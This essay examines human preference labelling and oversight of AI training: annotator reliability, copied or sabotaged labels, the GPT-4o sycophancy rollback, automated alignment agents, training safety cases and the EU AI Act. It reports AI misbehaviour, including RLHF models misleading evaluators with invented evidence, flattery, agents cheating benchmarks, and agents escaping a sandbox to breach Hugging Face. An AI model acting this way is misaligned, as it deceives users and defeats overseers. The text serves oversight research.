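The average scores for the PluriHarms prompts better indicate what happened. Two prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app, one on behalf of a "security researcher" and one from someone studying penetration testing. More than a fifth of annotators gave them scores over 30 points apart, yet the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. The individual differences cancelled out, as they would if many people were unsure. For the reactor prompts, a similar share of annotators differed by over 30 points, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Annotators tended to rate the first wording as worse, so most of them probably did have a judgement, and it depended on the wording. They may have been wrong to treat the requests differently, or may have thought that "ignoring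 alarms" showed a more reckless intention.

### What happened when the inconsistent annotators were removed

The paper reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. The consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, which suggests that unreliable labels make a dataset too permissive.

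This analysis used a different measure of inconsistency, because PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts. For each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, the researchers calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in random groups of that person's ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 is interpreted as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but a thoughtful annotator may rate prompts within a theme differently because the prompts themselves differ. Suppose one person gives every prompt about weapons 90 and every prompt about money 20. The ratio is zero, which counts as perfectly consistent. Another person reads each prompt closely and gives scores from 10 to 90 within both themes, depending on what the user wants to know, so their ratio is about 1. The measure may therefore partly separate people who judge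 by topic from people who judge case by case, and removing the second group would discard some of the most careful labels.

The two headline figures also need correcting or explaining. The researchers divided the annotators at the median ratio, and 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half moves the overall mean by only about half that, 6.6 points. For the verdicts, they repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority. Using only the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half changed 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be about 11%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which suggests the published figure may combine them. Using a random half of the annotators would probably also have changed some verdicts on borderline prompts, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

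This measure is still associated with more lenient ratings (a correlation of −0.65), and there is good evidence that some individual labels mean very little. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who had a high ratio, so developers could not screen for it at recruitment. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting these labels would improve a reward model.

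Their cheapest remedy is to repeat 5 to 8% of the items, with at least 20 others in between. For 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. The repeats would identify annotators who answer at random, though they can't distinguish a non-attitude from a constructed preference. For more important datasets, they suggest adding reworded items, and for the most important, retesting annotators after a week or two and interviewing some of them about how they understood the criteria. A developer could also let annotators say they have no preference, since adding a "don't know" option to surveys changes the answers considerably.

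### Training with unreliable annotators

When several people label each pair, a developer can estimate who is reliable without asking anyone to label the same pair twice. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) first estimate which answer in each pair is better, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable. They then re-estimate each annotator's reliability from how often that person's labels match those estimates, and repeat both steps until the estimates stabilize.

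The result can overrule a majority. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time chooses answer A, while two who are right 60% of the time choose B. If both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

so A is probably better (80%) although it lost the vote. If the estimate is a tie, the method drops the pair. It also gives contested pairs less weight in training. With equally reliable annotators and the standard setting, a pair with a 3–2 vote has about 58% of the weight of a unanimous one.

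Huang and colleagues added this to several training methods, including DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen starting model. The table shows some of their win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. An LLM judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model.

| Model, method and dataset | Before preference training | Ordinary training | With reliability estimates |
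|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO, MultiPref | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO, MultiPref | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO, MultiPref | 74.4% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO, HelpSteer2 | 36.9% | 6.1% | 26.1% |

Most of the gains were modest, and a few results were slightly worse. The largest gain came where ordinary training had badly damaged the model, which still ended well below its starting point. Part of the benefit may come from discarding ambiguous pairs, because the share of ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Simply removing the pairs annotators were least confident about raised the first result in the table from 43.7% to 45.2%. All the labels concerned helpfulness, so the experiments give no direct evidence about safety.

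The method also treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. If four annotators share a misconception and a fifth knows better, the fifth will look unreliable and lose influence. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers grouped labels by their position in each record, but the labels in one position may have come from many people.

### Judgements handed to a machine

For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One admitted using it and showed what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said that in a group of thousands, "there are tons that have been caught." According to an internal document, some projects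 have more than 10,000 contractors.

Under the rules Cox obtained, contractors may not use AI, and the people who check their work may not use AI detectors, which are unreliable according to the document. The checkers instead look for repetitive words, certain punctuation habits and very quick work. They must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Mercor, which supplied two of the contractors, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

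A fourth contractor had trained models for various AI companies, though Cox does not say that OpenAI was one of them. This person admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst one, but doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of others were rating answers too.

These accounts come from a handful of anonymous people, so they show that both practices occur but not how often. In an earlier experiment, described in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked crowd workers to summarise research abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46% of them used a language model. Writing a summary takes longer than choosing between two answers, so the figure may be lower for preference labels.

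The fourth contractor's doubt is partly justified, because other people's labels can outweigh bad ones. How well they do so depends on the kind of bad label. Suppose that careful annotators choose the better answer in a certain pair 80% of the time, and that either 10% or 40% of annotators do something else:

| What the other annotators do | Labels for the better answer, if they are 10% | If they are 40% |
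|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 77% | 68% |
| Choose the answer they think is worse | 74% | 56% |
| Copy an AI model that is wrong about this pair | 72% | 48% |
| Copy an AI model that is right about this pair | 82% | 88% |

Labellers who choose at random weaken the signal but can't reverse it. Saboteurs do more damage, but they would need to make up half of the workforce to reverse the majority. Labellers who copy the same AI model can reverse it on the pairs the model gets wrong while making up less than 40% of the workforce, because they all make the same errors.

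Copying also makes labels look better. Accuracy rises on the pairs the model gets right, and copiers agree with one another on all pairs. A developer who checks quality by measuring agreement would see an improvement. Huang and colleagues' proposed method could give copiers extra weight, because it would treat their agreement as a sign of reliability.

In a safety test, labels that annotators copy from the model being tested hide the errors the test should find. Suppose an LLM judge misses 30 of 100 harmful answers, and 40% of the supposedly human labels come from the same model. The other annotators label accurately and catch 18 of the 30 misses. The labels then mark 88 answers as harmful, of which the judge caught 70, so its apparent miss rate is about 20% instead of 30%. If no annotator had used AI, the test would have exposed all 30 misses.

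### Annotators who see AI suggestions

A model can influence labels even when annotators follow the rules. Some labelling projects show annotators a model's suggested label and ask them to accept or correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with crowd workers on subjective labelling tasks. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but the workers adopted them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed. Language models graded against those labels scored higher than they did against labels from people who had worked without suggestions.

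This result fits what Shi and colleagues and Jain and colleagues found when they showed raters a model's answers. A suggestion is most dangerous on subjective questions, because several labels may seem reasonable and the annotator has no strong reason to reject the one shown. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, a paper about labelled data in education, warn of "circular validation" when language models act as annotators and judges. They recommend auditing these labels for known biases, such as a preference for answers that look polished or cite authorities.

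AI tools can still improve labels under the right conditions. They did so for Liu and colleagues' annotators, who could use them to check claims but had to make the final decision themselves. A developer who wants both AI help and independent judgement could ask annotators to record their own view first, then show them the AI's view and keep both labels. If people then change their minds mostly when the AI is right, the tool is helping. Testing that requires some items with reliably known answers.

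### Time, pay and attention

Careful labelling can take a lot of work. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* adds that they first summarise what the user was trying to do, then criticise several versions of the reply and rate each from one to seven. Writing the summary should make contractors read the conversation properly, but it also gives tired contractors a reason to use a language model, which can write the summary in seconds.

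The job can be insecure. Futurism reports that Mercor suddenly dismissed thousands of labellers, then rehired them for a similar project at much lower pay, and that its contractors have to install time-tracking software. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* cites pay above $50 an hour on some assignments, so low pay can't be the whole explanation for poor labels. The contractor who admitted using AI complained that the work brought no joy and no sense of contributing to society.

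None of these reports compares labels produced under different conditions, so they can't show how much higher pay or more time would help. Time tracking can reveal someone who judges two long answers in five seconds, but it can't distinguish careful reading from leaving the page open. Hidden items with known answers test attention more directly. If an annotator should get 95% of easy items right, a score of 12 out of 20 is strong evidence of a problem. These items are less good at catching people who copy from an AI, because the AI will usually get the easy ones right too.

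### Sincere preferences for the wrong answer

An attentive annotator who works alone can still prefer a worse answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five leading AI assistants of the time told users what they wanted to hear on several tasks, for example by giving up a correct answer when the user questioned it.

The researchers examined 15,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs to see whether human labels had encouraged this behaviour. A language model described how the answers in each pair differed, such as which was more truthful or better written, and a statistical model estimated which differences predicted the annotators' choices. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors. The researchers also wrote answers to users who believed something false, some correcting the misconception and others persuasively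 endorsing it. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred the endorsement.

The annotators in Anthropic's data rated conversations they had held themselves, so an answer that agreed with the user also agreed with the person rating it. Someone who rates a stranger's conversation isn't being flattered and may judge more impartially. But an annotator who shares the user's misconception will still reward an answer that endorses it.

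In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model trains on imperfect approval. They used ordinary RLHF on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, and the researchers checked those judgments against the truth.

Training made the answers more convincing but not more often correct. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs. Suppose, for example, that a model answers 100 questions correctly and 100 wrongly, and people accept 80 of the correct answers and 40 of the wrong ones. The model then appears to be 60% accurate. If training raises the number of accepted wrong answers to 64, the model appears to be 72% accurate,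 although its true accuracy is still 50%.

The models learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that were harder to read or that passed the simple tests people tried, although nobody had trained them to deceive. This is a form of over-optimisation that exploits weaknesses in the human judges as well as in the reward model. The models were small by current standards and the evaluators had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current training.

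Later evidence suggests that people still prefer flattering answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 newer models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers about a personal conflict made people more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated these answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. A developer who trained on such ratings would reward answers that cause this harm, even if every participant rated them honestly.

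Developers can try to counter this through the instructions they give annotators. The contractors on Project Lily work to make replies less sycophantic, which became a priority for OpenAI after GPT-4o was criticised for flattery. Telling annotators to mark down flattery should help when they can recognise it, but it does little when they believe the flattering answer is true. Cox gives no figures on whether the ratings have changed the model's behaviour.

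Agreement between annotators can't reveal this kind of error either. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a team that defines a pupil's engagement as raising a hand. The team may agree almost perfectly, but a model trained on its labels will still misclassify pupils who are quietly engaged. Thomas and colleagues recommend checking whether labels predict the outcome that matters, such as later learning. For medical advice, the equivalent would be to check whether the answers people prefer lead to better decisions.

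### Helping annotators judge better

When labelling errors come from missing knowledge, the most direct remedy is to use experts, as in the Google Ads experiments, where they replaced crowd workers. A pharmacist is more likely than a crowd worker to notice a dangerous drug interaction in a fluent answer. But expertise is narrow, and specialists can disagree for good reasons. Thomas and colleagues describe a tutor's hint that one experienced teacher might regard as good support and another as giving the answer away. In such cases, a developer needs to decide what the model should do before asking anyone to label examples.

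More time helps annotators who have some way to check an answer. With only three minutes, they may have to trust the argument, but an hour with the full passage lets them look for a sentence that contradicts the answer. Annotators without the passage or the relevant knowledge might only become more confident with an extra hour. Wen and colleagues did not compare time limits, so their experiment can't show how much of the rise in false positives would remain with more time.

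AI-written critiques point people to possible errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model at OpenAI to criticise code. In 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors, annotators preferred the model's critiques to those written by people. The model caught more bugs than paid contractors did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. Code suits this approach because an annotator can often run the program to see whether a reported bug is real. A mistaken criticism of medical or political advice is harder to check, so an annotator might adopt it.

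Debate gives the annotator arguments from both sides. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training for approval made people easier to mislead. The results probably differ because a debater has an opponent who gains by exposing false claims, and an ordinary model does not.

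Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with models as judges instead of people. When the debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't see, the judges did better with debate than by answering directly. Results were mixed on tasks where both had the same information, such as mathematics. Debate may therefore help annotators most when the evidence is short and quotable, and less when they have to follow a long chain of reasoning.

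### What more labels can correct

Whether extra labels help depends on which way the average annotator leans. The table shows how often a majority chooses the better answer when annotators make their errors independently:

| Chance that one label is right | 1 label | 5 labels | 25 labels | 101 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, as with a weak but real preference | 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 50%, as with no preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
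| 40%, as with a mistake that most people make | 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

More labels therefore correct for hesitation, carelessness and occasional random clicking, as long as enough annotators have a real preference for the better answer. Training a reward model averages out some of these errors even when each pair has only one label, because the model learns from many similar pairs. If nobody has a preference, extra labels can only show that the answers are nearly tied. Extra labels also don't remove the effects of wording. More annotators would only make the estimate of the 15-point gap between the two reactor prompts more precise.

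Labels that annotators copy from an AI do serious harm only when there are many of them. If careful annotators are right 80% of the time and the rest copy the AI, then on a pair the AI gets wrong, new labels help only while copiers make up less than 37.5% of the workforce. Above that share, each new batch makes the AI's mistake look more like a human consensus. Before collecting more labels, the developer has to make them independent again, by finding the copiers or changing the conditions that lead people to copy.

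When most annotators sincerely make the same mistake, collecting more labels of the same kind makes the result worse. If a wrong answer convinces 60% of people after three minutes, the majority in a group of 101 will approve it about 98% of the time. A few labels from people who have the source documents, relevant expertise or a good argument for the other side would help more than thousands from the original group.

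## Giving feedback and having the power to stop

Oversight requires both understanding a model's behaviour and having the power to stop or change it. Annotators often understand the small part of the behaviour they see, but they usually don't have that power. A pharmacist who spots a dangerous drug interaction may give a better label than a thousand crowd workers, but somebody else decides whether to continue the training run or release the model.

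### A million annotators or one reviewer

Two imaginary developers illustrate how separate labelling and oversight can be. The first has a million annotators, who each label one preference pair and have no say over whether the model is released. The second trains only on AI feedback but can't release a model until one reviewer, who labels nothing, approves it.

Suppose an annotator at the first company sees an answer that explains how to track a former partner's phone. All the annotator can do is choose the other answer, and that choice is one label in a million. If 600,000 labels favour some trait and 400,000 count against it, training will normally strengthen the trait, even if the annotators in the minority have noticed a serious problem. Even if all the annotators agreed, their labels couldn't stop a release, because the developer could ignore them or release the model before training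 on them.

The reviewer at the second company can stop a release alone, but refusing doesn't improve the model or explain what went wrong. The reviewer also can't read more than a tiny fraction of what the model will write, while the annotators' labels influence all of it. A reviewer who receives only a page of average test scores can stop the model but can't see what it does. Labelling can support oversight by supplying that evidence, for example through accurate human labels on a random sample of answers.

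The first company is probably better at reducing common faults, such as rudeness, and the second at containing a severe fault that training missed. Human control therefore doesn't automatically fall when AI labels replace human ones, or rise when a company hires more annotators. The argument for human labelling holds only if human judgement arrives in time to change the outcome, which depends on who can hold the model back.

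### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

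OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness that had each looked beneficial. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

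Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the user signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the candid one. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the user signal has 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4 points. If the user signal's share rises to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2 points, even though the main signal still favours the candid answer by 1 point.

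Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. These ratings are unusual labels because users give them to single answers, without a second answer for comparison. Like the annotators in Anthropic's data, users also rate their own conversations, which makes flattery more tempting to reward.

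OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it found |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results, but no test for sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users |
| A/B test, which gave the update to a small number of users | These users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |

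The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing as the reward OpenAI had just added to training. If flattery raises both the reward and the test results, a good result can't show whether the model has become more flattering.

The expert testers didn't identify sycophancy either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to trust a large set of good scores over their unease and released the update. Lambert thinks this is a natural mistake for researchers, who spend their careers improving scores and find it risky to rely on an impression. But good scores are no evidence about flattery if none of them measures it.

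The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI has since called the release the wrong decision and changed its approval process. It committed to treating deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let users opt into a trial phase to give feedback before a launch. Three months later, Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged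 for anyone to verify them. Outsiders also didn't know who had approved the update.

More human feedback probably made this model worse. It isn't certain that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were the cause, because OpenAI called its assessment an early one and published no comparison with only that signal removed. It is clearer that oversight failed, because the testers saw the behaviour but couldn't stop the release, and the people who could stop it gave more weight to users' approval.

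Giving testers a veto would also delay some sound updates. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious flaw that the tests miss, and that testers feel uneasy about 70% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would stop 7 of the 10 flawed ones and delay 18 sound ones. OpenAI estimated that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and another week of testing does far less harm than giving them a model that praises someone for stopping medication. The veto would not be worthwhile if a delay did as much harm as a flawed release.

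### When models do the improvement work

People designed the changes in the GPT-4o update, but models can now do much of that work. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) described an agent that corrects safety failures in other models with very little human help. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reported tests of this kind of automation on ten failures, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner carried out in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

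| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to reduce |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage |
| Deception | Stating something the model has internally marked as false |
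| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's real goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing |

For each failure, the automated researchers worked as follows:

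1. Four agents search the literature and write a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and earlier results, and each proposes a training method.
3. Each agent describes its method in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checks the code for shortcuts such as training on test data or copying a stronger model.
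4. The agent trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate evaluator scores the result on three to five benchmarks and adds it to a shared leaderboard.

The agents repeat the last four steps for up to 48 hours. The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

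Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1. The agents try to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method with shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 therefore gets zero, although its ordinary average is 0.33.

The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the ones chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Almost none of this used new human labels. Most of the methods trained the model on its own outputs, labelled by simple rules.

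Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 human researchers. The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

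The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. The unseen benchmark partly guards against this, but the comparison is still weak evidence of what a researcher could achieve with a week and the same equipment.

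The check for lost abilities was also loose. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failed methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check passed these methods because it had too few test questions to reliably catch falls smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

People still decided what counted as a failure by choosing the ten behaviours and the benchmarks. They inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand before accepting each benchmark. After that, the agents chose the methods and automatic graders decided which ones worked. This suits known problems, but Chen and colleagues warn that the agents have nothing to improve when a failure is new or rare and has no benchmark. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI similarly had no launch test for sycophancy, but people noticed that something was wrong even though they couldn't name it.

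People also have to decide whether to trust the automation. After each run, another model searched the agents' records for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the cases it flagged. The review confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had only rerun a method in the hope of a lucky score, but some had imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 had also proposed the methods and approved the code, so an error it makes consistently could pass all three stages.

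In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score in simulated adversarial conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. It used only about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training. Nobody had to label preference pairs. People still have to decide whether Anthropic should release the resulting model, and they would need evidence beyond the score the agent was trying to raise.

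### Safety cases before training continues

A model can do damage before anyone considers releasing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most capable models.

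The long-term aim is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the term to training as well as deployment. OpenAI accepts that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

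According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, developers should document that training doesn't reward bad behaviour, that the model can't get out of its test environment, and that monitoring would catch known kinds of misconduct. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends manual review of training datasets alongside checks by AI agents, and that it tells developers to adjust graders to penalise models for exploiting tests.

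Developers who use AI feedback should also be able to find everything a model helped to produce, including data it generated and answers it graded, if it turns out to be misaligned, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. A misaligned AI judge could have labelled the training data for several later models, far more than the few thousand labels a bad human annotator may spoil.

People who don't have to label anything make the most important decisions. Someone other than the safety case's author looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the training run.

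Separate vetoes can stop more dangerous runs than averaged labels, but they can also delay more sound ones. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of recognising a dangerous run, independently of the others. A majority vote would stop the run 35% of the time, while letting any one reviewer stop it would succeed 78% of the time. If each reviewer also objected wrongly to 5% of sound runs, the veto rule would delay 14% of them and the majority rule fewer than 1%. The veto's advantage shrinks if all three reviewers make the same mistakes, for example because they rely on the same misleading document.

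OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice, and they cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes them but would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold the power alone. He also doubts that a list of known risks would be enough for a much more capable model, because the fatal risk might not be on it.

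Developers can also break a written rule by accident. The guidelines tell them to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automatic graders, because a model that earns rewards for its reasoning may learn to make it look harmless. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined OpenAI's finding that graders had accidentally seen this reasoning during the training of some recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's fairly reassuring analysis of the consequences, but a safety case that assumed the rule was working would have been wrong.

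OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. This was an easier decision than the one about GPT-4o in 2025, because the tests themselves gave poor results. The cancellation doesn't show what OpenAI would do if the scores were good and only a few testers were uneasy. By November, a model needed one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

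### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act (2024) also treats labelling and human oversight separately, covering labelling in Article 10 and oversight in Article 14. Both articles concern high-risk AI systems, which include those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or mark students' work, as well as safety components in some regulated products.

Article 10 requires providers to properly manage the data used to train, validate and test such systems, including its annotation and labelling. They must also check for biases, and their data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The article doesn't require that humans produce the labels.

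Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Suppose a company builds a tool that ranks job applicants, using a language model fine-tuned on 20,000 applications that recruiters labelled. Article 10 covers how the company prepared those labels. Article 14 covers whether a recruiter can understand a ranking, reject it and switch the tool off. A company that prepared the labels well but gave recruiters no way to override the ranking would still break the law.

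Neither article is in force for these systems yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

General-purpose language models fall under separate rules. Developers of models that pose systemic risk, a category OpenAI addresses in its governance framework for frontier models, have extra duties. These include evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, but they don't require training on human preference labels. A developer could train a language model entirely on AI feedback and automatic checks without breaching Article 10 or 14. If another company then used that model to rank job applicants, people would still have to be able to oversee the ranking.

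### When a veto is only a signature

Reviewers with veto power may lack the time or understanding to use it. Someone who has an hour to read a 200-page safety case will probably sign it. Monitoring creates the same problem every day. If a system raises 200 serious alerts a day and each takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes 50 hours. Three people working eight-hour days could spend only about seven minutes on each alert.

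A partial solution is to stop training by default until someone approves it. A shortage of reviewers then causes delays, whereas it would let dangerous runs through if training continued until someone objected. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule of this kind. When an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI's teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

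Under the September guidelines, the run pauses automatically only if nobody acknowledges the alert in time. A tired employee could acknowledge it in seconds and leave the run going. A stricter rule would pause the run until somebody recorded why the alert was false.

There is some evidence that people can respond quickly enough. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI also replayed the July attack with its new monitoring. The alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI had improved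 the monitoring in response to that attack.

Time doesn't help reviewers much if they can't tell whether what they see is dangerous. In InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They propose shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which developers could raise as safety techniques improve. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. The proposal leaves open who would enforce these rules.

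Reviewers also need less understanding if the developer has to show that a training run is safe. An aviation regulator can refuse to certify an aircraft without knowing how to redesign it, and a reviewer can refuse a training run because the evidence is unclear. This works only if the reviewer can realistically refuse. A chief scientist who rejected every model that nobody fully understood might soon reject all of them, at great cost to his employer.

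Outside experts could add time and independence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, is to have six people working inside the company for four months, with access to training data, unreleased models and monitoring systems. OpenAI can ask the evaluators to remove confidential information from their reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi thinks highly of the four organisations but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. The evaluators' job is to investigate and report. That can inform a veto, but the agreements he describes don't give them one.

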